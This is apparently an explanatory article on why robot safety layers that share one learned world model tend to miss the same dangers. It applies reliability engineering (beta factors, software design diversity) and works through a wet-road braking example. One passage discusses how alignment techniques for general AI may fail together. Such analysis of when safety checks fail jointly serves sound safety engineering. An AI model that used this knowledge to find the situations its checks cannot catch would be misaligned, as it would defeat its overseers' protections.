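# Correlated Failures When Safety Layers Share One World Model

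## What are the safety layers, and what do they share?

A safety layer is a component that checks what a learning machine is about to do and intervenes when the action looks dangerous. Engineers often give a robot several layers, expecting one to catch what another misses. Layers that share a part are prone to correlated failures, in which they miss the same danger at the same time. In many recent robot experiments, the shared part is a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions.

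### Reinforcement learning and world models

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, the agent, by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation of the new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. While learning, the agent has to try actions with unknown results, and some of them do damage. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it seriously limits the method's use on robots that work near people, according to the survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024). Some agents learn only from the rewards they experience.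 Others also use a model to predict what their actions will do. This greatly reduces the number of trial runs needed, but a policy that does well in the model can do badly on the real machine.

Control engineers have used predictive models since the 1960s and 1970s (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, *stable-worldmodel*, 2026). Back then people mostly wrote the equations by hand, whereas a world model learns them from recordings, often camera images. Researchers use the term loosely, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists video predictors and even implicit structures inside large policies as things called world models. The survey's own, narrower definition is the relevant one for safety layers. It defines a world model as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

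This kind of world model has two main parts. The encoder network turns an observation, such as a 64-by-64-pixel image, into a compact vector called the latent. The dynamics model takes the latent and an action and predicts the next latent. Repeating this step from each new prediction produces a whole imagined future, so a planner can compare plans without moving the robot. Planners, policies and safety layers use the world model's output to choose actions, which the model does not do itself.

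The latent is a state abstraction, a simplified description of the world that treats some different situations as the same. The simplification is deliberate, because a robot does not need the color of the wallpaper to cross a room, and a description that omits it is easier to learn from. But training an encoder to support good predictions or good task performance does not guarantee that it keeps every difference that matters for safety.

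### Three layers

Picture a delivery robot rolling down a corridor toward a flight of stairs. Its policy proposes another second at full speed.

A shield uses a model to check whether the agent's proposed action could break a stated safety rule in the current state, and replaces the action if it could. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield before training starts, from a formal safety rule and a simplified description of how the environment behaves. It can be placed before the agent, where it offers only safe actions, or after the agent, where it corrects unsafe ones. They illustrate the need for a model with a car heading for a cliff. An alarm at the edge would come too late for the car to stop, so the shield must predict which states the car can no longer stop from and keep it out of them.

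A shield can also work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that calculates the risk of every state-action pair in a small grid world with lava, then blocks the risky ones. Agents trained with it, at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, committed only a few violations, while an agent without a shield earned reasonable rewards but kept committing violations throughout training. But the quality of the protection depends on the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a shield needs the dynamics relevant to safety, and that estimating them from data introduces statistical errors that undermine its guarantee.

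A barrier function gives every state a number, which is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. For the delivery robot, the number could be the distance left before the stairs minus the distance it needs to stop. The layer takes in the state and the proposed action and computes how fast the number would fall. The permitted rate shrinks as the number approaches zero, so the robot has to approach the stairs more and more slowly. If the proposed action breaks the limit, the layer substitutes the closest action that respects it, which is often a slight correction where a cruder layer would brake hard. This calculation also needs a model, since the same motor command slows a light robot faster than a loaded one. Guerrier and colleagues count this dependence on a model among the main limitations of basic barrier functions, and Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement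 Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call it a key drawback of shields built from logical rules.

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how far a prediction should be trusted. A common way to produce one is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that all predict the same thing. Their predictions tend to agree where training data were plentiful and diverge in situations that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The amount of disagreement is the uncertainty estimate. The safety layer takes the latent and the proposed action as input. When the disagreement passes a threshold, the layer treats the action as unsafe and hands control to a backup policy, a fallback behavior such as braking. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes an existing system, UNISafe, that uses ensemble disagreement in this way.

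The uncertainty estimate is useful when the model is wrong and the shield and the barrier function have both relied on its prediction. If the model correctly predicts that the robot will fall down the stairs, the networks will probably all agree, so their disagreement stays low and the other two layers have to stop the robot. An engineer can therefore learn very little about the uncertainty estimate from its performance on ordinary, well-predicted dangers.

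### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means using several protective layers so that if one fails, another catches the failure. The idea began as a military strategy of several defensive lines instead of one strong one, and the nuclear industry made it a design principle. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) give the example of a ship in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Four reasonably reliable engines are less likely to leave the ship adrift than one engine, however much work went into that one. Drouin and colleagues add that total engine failure is even less likely if the engines are of different types, such as nuclear steam and diesel.

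The benefit of using several layers depends on their miss rates multiplying. A demand is an occasion on which a safety layer has to act, which here means a dangerous proposed action. If three layers each miss one in a hundred demands, the shield lets through 10,000 of a million dangerous actions. If the barrier function misses one in a hundred of those, 100 remain. If the uncertainty estimate then misses one in a hundred of the remainder, one action gets past all three layers, a combined miss rate of one in a million.

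Each step assumes that a layer performs as well on the actions its predecessor missed as it does on dangerous actions in general. This independence assumption is strong, because the actions that slip past a shield are the ones its model got wrong, not a random sample. If the barrier function uses the same model, it will probably do much worse on those actions. In the extreme case, where all three layers miss the same 10,000 actions, the second and third layers contribute nothing and the miss rate stays at one in a hundred. Even if one flaw in the model lets only one dangerous action in a thousand past every layer, at least 1,000 actions in the million get through. Reliability engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of a component's failures that come from such a common cause.

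Nuclear regulators have long included independence in their definition of defense in depth. In its *Fundamental Safety Principles*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes defense in depth as consecutive and independent levels of protection, and calls their independent effectiveness a "necessary element". AI developers use the term more loosely. The 2026 book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

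### What layers can have in common

A failure classifier, a safety value and a backup policy can all derive from the same recordings. To compare existing safety methods, Cao and Bansal trained one world model for each task on recordings of successes and failures, and trained a classifier on the same recordings to recognize failures. They then used the futures predicted by the world model to train a safety value, which scores how well the robot can still avoid failure, and a backup policy, which takes over when the score is too low. A layer that makes decisions from a world model's latents in this way is called a latent safety filter. An ensemble trained on the same latents adds another signal but no new source of information about the world.

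The table lists the parts that layers can share, using the delivery robot and a wet floor in front of the stairs as the example.

| Shared part | What the layers get from it | A flaw that affects all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The raw observation | The camera cannot pick up a thin film of water |
| Encoder | The latent | Wet and dry floors produce the same latent |
| Dynamics model | The predicted next latent | It predicts dry-floor braking on a wet floor |
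| Training data | The experience behind every learned part | Nobody recorded the robot on a wet floor |
| Failure labels | Examples of what counts as unsafe | The labels mark a damaging skid as safe |
| Backup policy | The action that follows a refusal | Hard braking sends the robot into a skid |

Shared training data are easy to overlook because the layers can look separate on a diagram. Two teams could build their own encoders and dynamics models and share only the recordings, but if the recordings contain no wet floor, both models' predictions about wet floors will be guesses. Labels can also introduce a shared error. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method in which a person marks the camera images that show a failure, such as the contents of a bag spilled on a table. The method assumes that the image alone reveals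 the failure. When it doesn't, the example enters the training set as safe, and every layer trained on those labels learns the same mistake.

Sharing a backup policy causes a slightly different kind of failure. All three layers can correctly detect the danger and block the action, but the robot can still be lost because the only backup they have does not work.

Errors in the dynamics model and the encoder need to be distinguished carefully, because both components are part of the world model and people tend to call either error "model error." Suppose the encoder registers the shine on the wet floor, so that wet and dry floors have different latents, but the dynamics model has learned braking only on dry floors. It predicts that the robot will stop half a meter short of the stairs. The shield finds no violation, and the barrier function's value falls slowly enough to pass. Unless the uncertainty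 estimate reacts to the unfamiliar latent, the robot slides over the edge. The layers were wrong about what would happen next, but the latent contained the information they needed, and a better dynamics model could have used it.

Now suppose the encoder discards the shine. Wet and dry floors then produce the same latent, and any layer whose only inputs are the latent and the action must produce the same output for both. Adding a second dynamics model that uses the same latent would not help, however accurate it was. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) makes this argument for safety values, latent barrier functions and monitors of model error. The paper also distinguishes information the encoder discards from information the sensors never captured. If the shine is in the camera image, a second encoder reading the same camera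 can recover it; otherwise, the robot needs another sensor.

A distinction missing from a world model can be harder to notice than a bad prediction. When a dynamics model gets the braking distance wrong, the robot's next observations will often contradict it, though perhaps too late. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system in which the latent state evolves exactly as predicted while the physical state becomes increasingly unsafe. Their mathematical example shows that this can happen, but doesn't indicate how often it does.

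More direct evidence suggests that current world models have trouble on both counts. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) require a faithful model to preserve the full state in its latent and to make predictions that match what the encoder produces after the real action. They tested three well-known models on three simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and found that none solved its task by modeling the dynamics faithfully. Predictions from images departed from the real trajectory of the cart and pole within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. They also trained separate networks to read physical quantities out of the latents. These networks recovered positions well, with errors mostly 0 to 7 percent of those from a control trained on shuffled answers, but the range for velocities was 3 to 22 percent, and models working from images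 did clearly worse than models given the true state. A safety layer needs velocity to judge braking distance. One of the three models was DreamerV3, the design Cao and Bansal used under their safety layers. The tests did not measure joint failures of safety layers, and the tasks were deliberately easy, but the results make it unsafe to assume that a shared model is flawless.

The same worry has come up for AI systems without bodies. Developers of general-purpose AI are adopting defense in depth, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how independent the layers are when the layers are alignment techniques, methods meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. If ten techniques each failed with probability 0.1, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they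 were independent. If they were fully correlated, the probability would stay at 0.1, and nine of the ten would add no protection. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They find that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share almost all of these conditions. They call the comparison, which is based on argument and a reading of the literature, exploratory. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion, so the overlap doesn't provide a correlation that could be used to calculate how often they would fail together.

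Three safety layers that each miss one danger in a hundred would jointly miss one in a million if they were independent, and one in a hundred if they always failed together. Experiments can address a narrower question for robots, which is where the joint miss rate falls between those two figures when the shield, barrier function and uncertainty estimate all depend on the same world model.

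## What does reliability engineering say about redundant parts that fail together?

In the 1970s the Reactor Safety Study estimated the risks of US nuclear power plants. Since then engineers have recognized common-cause failure as a dominant contributor to the unreliability of redundant systems, according to Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*. Engineers developed their methods for hardware such as valves and sensors. In the 1980s software researchers asked whether redundant programs also fail together. Programs fail because of design errors, and a flaw in a world model resembles a design error more than a worn valve.

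### The beta factor

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more redundant parts, within a limited time, because of one shared cause. Rausand, in the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a part failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several parts failed the same way. For example, if two pressure sensors read through the same small pipe and solids plug it, both sensors stop responding. The solids are the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor, and an engineer can prevent the double failure by filtering out the solids or giving each sensor its own pipe. On the delivery robot, the root cause might be that the dynamics model was trained without recordings of the robot on a wet floor. The coupling factor is that all three layers use that model.

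The most common way to put a number on this is the beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced. It splits a part's failure rate into an independent portion, from causes that affect only that part, and a common portion, from causes that fail the whole redundant group:

failure rate = independent rate + common rate

beta = common rate ÷ failure rate

Beta is therefore also the probability that the whole group has failed, given that one part has.

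The same split works for failures per demand. Suppose three layers each miss 1 demand in 100, and beta is 0.1. A tenth of each layer's misses, or 1 demand in 1,000, come from causes that defeat all three layers. Each layer's other misses are independent, at 0.009 per demand, so the chance that all three layers miss the same demand this way is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or less than one in a million. The stack therefore misses about 1 demand in 1,000, almost entirely from common causes, which is a thousand times the rate for fully independent layers. The table shows how many of a million dangerous actions get through.

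| Number of layers | Beta = 0 | Beta = 0.01 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |

With beta at 0.1, the second layer is well worth having, the third stops only 80 more actions in a million, and the fourth stops about one. For a three-layer stack, lowering beta to 0.01 helps far more than adding any number of layers. The model also slightly understates the benefit of lowering beta. As Rausand notes, it holds each part's total failure rate constant, so failures removed from the common portion reappear in the independent one. An engineer who removes a shared cause would normally expect those failures to disappear.

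Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, put generic beta factors at around 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment, citing IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They add that values are larger when parts share their environment, design or maintenance. Rausand says the standard's checklist for scoring a particular installation gives 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic units that make decisions and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

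Field data suggest that these values can be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and discussed them with the staff who ran the equipment. They estimated beta factors of 11 to 20 percent, lowest for pressure safety valves and highest for fire dampers, whereas a 2013 industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent for these types of equipment. The estimates are rough because shared causes were spread very unevenly, and some installations had no common-cause events for certain equipment. Still, Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier predictions for redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic. At a beta of 0.2, the three layers would let through about 2,000 dangerous actions in a million.

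The beta factor model also assumes that a failure involves either one part or the entire group, so it cannot represent an error that defeats the shield and the barrier function but not the uncertainty estimate. More detailed models give each group size its own probability, but data for them are scarce because large joint failures are rare. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a system of four redundant parts with 36 recorded failures, of which 35 involved one part and one involved two. Although all four had never been seen to fail together, the estimated probability that a failure involves all four was 0.001 under one reasonable set of starting assumptions and 0.025 under another.

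Knowing how often pairs of parts fail together is also not enough to predict how many parts of a larger system will fail at once. Lagos and Ávila adjusted six failure models so that any two parts had the same beta factor of 50 percent. In systems of 30 parts, the average number that failed at the first failure event still ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. An engineer who tests a shield, a barrier function and the uncertainty estimate in pairs has therefore not measured how often all three fail together.

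### Separately written programs

Software does not wear out. If a program fails on a certain input, it and every identical copy will fail whenever exactly the same circumstances return, until someone fixes the fault. Running one program on three computers therefore protects against a broken chip but not against a bug. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that engineers call such failures systematic, although their timing is still a matter of chance because nobody knows which input will come next.

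One remedy is design diversity, in which separate teams write separate versions of the program. If the versions failed independently, their failure rates would multiply, as they do for independent safety layers. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that engineers could then demonstrate very high reliability with little testing, because each version would only have to meet a modest standard. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a program must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure before an engineer can be 99 percent confident that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000, and a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many demands. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million directly would therefore take about 4.6 million demands, but three independent versions would reach that rate together if each failed on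 no more than 1 demand in 100, which takes only about 460 demands per version to show.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that separately developed versions of a program fail independently. Their experiment produced 27 such versions. They ran each one on one million test cases and compared the results with those of another program they presumed correct. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption. According to Salako and Strigini's summary, pairs of versions failed together, on average, at a rate far above the square of the average failure rate but far below the failure rate of a single version.

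The redundancy did help. Knight and Leveson calculated that if three versions voted and the majority won, average reliability across all possible trios would be ten times better than that of the single versions, though some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues report that all the controlled experiments they know of had similar results, with several versions doing better on average than one. In an experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70 percent of the first one's failures. For a program that fails on 1 demand in 100, that would leave about 3 failures in 1,000 demands. If the two versions failed independently, the rate would be closer to 1 in 10,000.

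### Why separate teams fail on the same demands

A year before Knight and Leveson's paper, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation. They treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a team might produce. The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x. If only two possible programs fail on x, and a team has a 20 percent chance of writing one and a 40 percent chance of writing the other, then θ(x) is 0.6.

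Now let two teams work in the same way but without any contact. On a particular demand x their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The system has to deal with whatever demand comes next, however, so its joint failure probability is the average of θ² over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

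P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two parts failed independently, the probability of both failing on a demand would be the square of the mean failure probability. The true probability is that square plus the variance in failure probability across demands. Since a variance cannot be negative, the true probability is never lower than the square, and the two are equal only if all demands are equally difficult, which is almost never the case in practice.

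The effect can be very large. Suppose 1 percent of the delivery robot's dangerous demands involve a wet floor. A randomly drawn layer misses these with probability 0.9 and any other demand with probability 0.001, so its average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or just under 1 percent. If two layers failed independently, both would miss about 1 demand in 10,000. But both miss a wet floor with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and wet floors are 1 percent of demands, so the joint miss rate is about 0.8 percent, or some 80 times higher.

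Adding a third layer means averaging θ³ instead of θ², which lowers the joint miss rate only to 0.73 percent. Three layers whose developers never spoke to each other would therefore miss about 7,300 in every million dangerous actions, compared with the one in a million obtained by multiplying their miss rates.

Programs can be independent on every single demand and still fail together, because a failure is evidence about the demand. If a layer has just missed something, there is a 90 percent chance that the floor was wet, and on a wet floor the next layer will probably miss it too. Someone who already knew that the floor was wet would learn nothing more from the first miss.

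Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes an average over programs that teams might have written, and estimating θ for a real project would require many such programs. A finished pair can be much better or worse than the average. For such a pair, Littlewood and colleagues give a similar formula, in which the joint failure probability is the product of the two failure probabilities plus the covariance of the failures across demands. The covariance is positive when the two programs tend to fail on the same demands, and negative when one tends to fail where the other succeeds. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the level of dependence between two versions rather than assume it.

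### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams work in the same way, which makes the same demands difficult for both. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let them use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty, θA and θB, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

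P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, this term can be negative, and the two layers then fail together less often than independent layers would. Suppose the shield has trouble with wet floors, as before, while the barrier function handles them well but has the same trouble with glass walls, which make up another 1 percent of demands. Each layer still misses just under 1 percent of demands, but both miss the same demand only about 19 times in a million, compared with about 100 if they were independent.

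Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between two methods in Knight and Leveson's data. The correlation was negative in data from a second experiment, on planting errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They claim more modestly that any real difference in difficulty is better than none, provided the versions are otherwise equally reliable. A very different method that produces much worse programs can easily make the system worse.

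An engineer who adds an uncertainty estimate as a safety layer hopes for a negative covariance, which occurs if the networks in the ensemble disagree strongly in just the cases where the shield has relied on a wrong prediction. If the networks all agree on the wrong prediction, the covariance is positive and the extra layer adds little. Knowing that the two layers do different jobs is not enough to tell which case holds. Littlewood and colleagues make this point about systems whose channels measure different physical quantities. Separate sensors are a good defense against a sensor breaking, but a claim that design errors in the two channels are nearly uncorrelated needs its own evidence.

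### A shared ingredient

Both formulas assume that the draw of one program does not influence the draw of the other. Salako and Strigini call this the independent sampling assumption. It can hold even if two teams have the same blind spots because they went to similar schools and read the same reference books. Those blind spots make certain demands more difficult, and θ already includes that difficulty. Given θ, the teams can still make their mistakes independently.

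The assumption fails when the two developments have what Salako and Strigini call a common influence, an event or circumstance that could have turned out differently and that affects both programs. Examples are a mistaken correction to the specification and a set of test cases used on both. Ready-made products might both contain the same library. A shared world model fits this description well. Retraining it on other recordings, or from another random starting point, would probably move its errors to somewhat different places. Every layer built on the model inherits the errors from the training run that produced it.

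The layers then no longer fail independently even on a given demand. Salako and Strigini show that the probability of both failing on x becomes

θA(x) × θB(x) + covariance of the two difficulties on x, over the possible values of the common influence

Averaged over all demands, this adds another covariance term to Littlewood and Miller's formula.

Sharing a world model can make two layers fail together more often even when all demands are equally difficult, which is the best case in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Suppose training produces a world model that is wrong about any given demand with probability 0.01, and a layer misses a demand exactly when its world model is wrong. Two layers whose models err independently miss the same demand 1 time in 10,000, while two layers that share a model do so 1 time in 100. The variance of difficulty is zero in both cases, so the hundredfold difference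 comes entirely from sharing the model.

After training, the world model is no longer uncertain in this way. Salako and Strigini treat an influence with a known value as fixed and drop it from the random part of the calculation. The layers are still dependent, because each layer's difficulty is high on the demands that the fixed world model gets wrong and low on many others. This dependence appears as a covariance across demands. An engineer with one finished robot would see it as a set of situations in which the layers keep missing the same dangers.

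Salako and Strigini also prove that, if two versions come from identical development processes, replacing a common influence with two independent ones drawn from the same distribution cannot raise the average joint failure probability. The same holds for different processes as long as the influence helps or harms both versions together, as when a delivery deadline moves for both teams. In a safety stack, this would mean giving each layer its own world model, from its own training run and its own recordings.

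The theorem applies only if nothing else changes, and a team that divides a fixed number of recordings between two world models may end up with two worse models. Some common influences are also useful. When a project manager corrects an error in a shared specification, the correction removes a likely fault from every version, even if its wording makes a new mistake more likely in all of them. Salako and Strigini therefore reject the idea that complete isolation is always best. The joint failure rate depends on how often each version fails and how often the others fail with it, and sharing can reduce one while increasing the other.

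### From valves to world models

A common cause limits the benefit of redundancy in learned models as much as in valves. Hardware engineers give parts that are known to be shared their own entry in the calculation, a sensible rule that also applies to learned models. Hauge and colleagues describe a facility where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. One hydraulic unit powered all of them, and air had probably remained in its lines after an overhaul. The incident at first looked like a typical common-cause failure of the valves, but the hydraulic unit should ideally appear in the reliability model as a separate source of failure. The IAEA similarly reserves common-cause events for dependencies that the plant model does not already represent explicitly. When three layers use one world model, the dependency is known, so the world model's errors should have their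 own probability in the calculation. A beta factor can then cover whatever else the layers have in common.

The beta factor range of 1 to 10 percent describes equipment that engineers designed to be redundant and took some care to separate, so it does not apply to safety layers that share a world model. Beta factors rise when parts share a design, and three layers that take their predictions from one model share much more than two valves of the same make. Their beta factor could be 50 or 90 percent. In the wet-floor example, when one layer misses a demand, the next has an 81 percent chance of missing it too, even though their developers worked separately.

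Rising humidity in a room can damage all of its gas detectors, but Rausand notes that they will normally fail at different times, perhaps far apart. A technician who finds one dead detector may therefore still be able to save the others. Wyman and Johnson, writing about nuclear reactors in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, say that this spread over time is part of the reason existing systems coped with past common-mode failures, while identical software in identical systems can fail everywhere at once. An error in a shared world model resembles the software case. All the layers use the model to assess the same action at the same moment, so none fails early enough to give warning about the rest.

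Finally, the miss rate of a layer with a systematic error depends on how often the robot meets the situations that trigger the error, whereas a valve's failure rate is at least partly a property of the valve. Suppose an error in the shared model makes all three layers miss every dangerous demand involving a wet floor, and each layer independently misses 0.9 percent of other demands. In a dry season, when 1 dangerous demand in 1,000 involves a wet floor, each layer misses about 1 percent of demands and beta is 0.1. In a rainy season, when the share is 1 in 5, each layer misses about 21 percent and beta is 0.97, although neither the model nor the layers have changed. Littlewood and colleagues likewise warn that, for software in general, test results from one environment do not predict reliability in another unless demands arise in the same way.

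Salako and Strigini take the probabilities of the various demands as fixed and given, which is reasonable for a reactor protection system that acts only when something goes wrong. With a reinforcement learning agent, these probabilities may change even if the weather doesn't, because the agent's policy determines where the robot goes and what it tries to do there. Each round of training can therefore change which dangerous actions reach the safety layers and how many of them occur where the world model is wrong.

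## How can one model error pass all three layers?

A safety layer lets a dangerous action through when it calculates that the action is within some safety limit. The shield, the barrier function and the uncertainty estimate calculate different quantities, but all start from the dynamics model's prediction of what the action will do. The safety proofs for shields and barrier functions assume that the model is right or that its errors stay within known bounds.

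### What a shield's proof assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. At each turn, the environment produces an observation and the agent responds with an action. The environment can produce any observation allowed by the abstraction, their simplified description of how it behaves. An algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can follow the safety rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if that action is certain to lead to another state in the region.

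The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, since three seconds at the full rate could add 6 liters. If the water pressure rises and the valve lets in 4 liters per second, the shield still permits opening it at 93 liters. Three seconds would then add 12 liters, and with no outflow the tank would need room for 105.

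The proof requires the abstraction to be conservative, which means that it can be very imprecise but must include everything the real environment might do. The shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so the agent wins any play in which the environment does something outside it, including the one in which the tank overflows.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes another kind of shield, which checks each action as it is proposed. The shield simulates one step of the action, then runs the backup policy in simulation from the resulting state. If the backup policy safely reaches a state where it can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The robot starts in a state where the backup policy works and moves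 only to states where it still works, so the backup is always available. The theorem assumes known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception of obstacles. Bastani considers this reasonable for cars, because engineers can model their dynamics very well. With a learned dynamics model, though, the simulation shows only that the backup policy would work in the model.

Learned models usually don't meet the assumptions of either proof. A world model is trained to make predictions that are close on average, not to cover every possible outcome. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) says that provably safe reinforcement learning usually requires a model that describes the system conservatively.

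### Where the learned model enters a barrier function

Barrier functions usually apply to systems whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. Here f describes how the state changes by itself, u is the action, and g describes the action's effect. With h(x) as the barrier function, the layer accepts an action if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The gradient ∇h(x) shows how sensitive h is to each part of the state, such as position or speed. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 that sets how fast h may decrease. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) put this condition into a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, and demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

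A layer with a learned model has to use estimates of f and g, written f̂ and ĝ. Its calculated rate of change is then wrong by

∇h(x) · [(f̂(x) − f(x)) + (ĝ(x) − g(x))u]

When this number is positive, the safety margin is shrinking faster than the layer calculates. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) proves that, for a closely related safety function, the mismatch is at most the largest size of the gradient times the largest error of the model, and it tightens its safety condition by that amount. But the bound depends on the largest error anywhere in the region where the robot operates, while training provides only an estimate of the average error, which doesn't include errors on road surfaces missing from the data.

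Some methods also learn a correction. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) learns how model uncertainty affects the barrier function's rate of change, without first learning the whole dynamics. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction, and derives safety statements that hold with high probability. But if a Gaussian process is trained on many stops from 12 m/s, all on dry roads, and road surface is not among its inputs, its variance at 12 m/s will be small on a wet road too. Its predictions can be corrected only after wet-road measurements arrive.

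### What an ensemble measures

Let the members of an ensemble make predictions y₁, y₂ and so on, with mean ȳ, and let y be the true value. Then

average of (yᵢ − y)² = (ȳ − y)² + average of (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The last term is the members' disagreement, which the layer can calculate. The term before it is their shared error, which the layer cannot calculate without knowing the true value. If all the recordings support the same answer, networks trained on them are likely to agree, even when that answer no longer fits the conditions.

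### A car on a wet road

A car is traveling at 12 m/s and is 15 m from an obstacle. Its dynamics model has learned from dry roads that full braking slows the car by 6 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so the model predicts 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12 m. The policy proposes holding the current speed for another tenth of a second.

The barrier function h is the distance to the obstacle minus the predicted stopping distance. The engineer has chosen α(h) = 5h, so when this margin is 3 m, it may shrink at up to 15 m/s. The ensemble's members have learned braking rates between 5.8 and 6.2 m/s², and the ensemble layer rejects an action if their predicted stopping distances differ by more than 1 m.

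| Layer | Calculation with the learned model | Situation on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | After 0.1 s the car has 13.8 m left and needs 12 m, so braking still works | The car needs 24 m |
| Barrier function | The value is +3 m and would fall at 12 m/s, within the limit of 15 m/s | The true value is −9 m |
| Uncertainty estimate | Predictions run from 11.6 to 12.4 m, a difference of 0.8 m | The true distance is far outside this range |

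All three layers approve the action, but the road is wet, and the true braking rate is 3 m/s². Even if the car brakes fully right away, it hits the obstacle at √(144 − 2 × 3 × 15), or about 7.3 m/s. If it takes the approved action first, it hits the obstacle at about 7.8 m/s.

Using the ensemble more cautiously would not have helped. Even with the most pessimistic member's estimate, the barrier function would have shown a margin of 2.6 m. The three members estimate the braking rate at 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2, and their disagreement accounts for only about 0.3 percent of the average squared error. The rest comes from an error common to all three.

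The barrier layer uses the wrong braking rate twice, to calculate the stopping distance and to predict the effect of braking. Under full braking, the model predicts that the 3 m margin will stay constant. The margin would actually shrink at 6 m/s, because the car's braking rate is 3 m/s² lower than the model assumes and each 1 m/s of speed changes the calculated stopping distance by 2 m. The sensor readings differ from the model's predictions only once the car brakes. To stop in time, it had to start braking three-quarters of a second earlier, 24 m from the obstacle, when the layers calculated that it had 12 m to spare.

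A margin absorbs small errors. Braking immediately from 15 m would still work if the true rate were as low as 4.8 m/s², a fifth below the learned rate.

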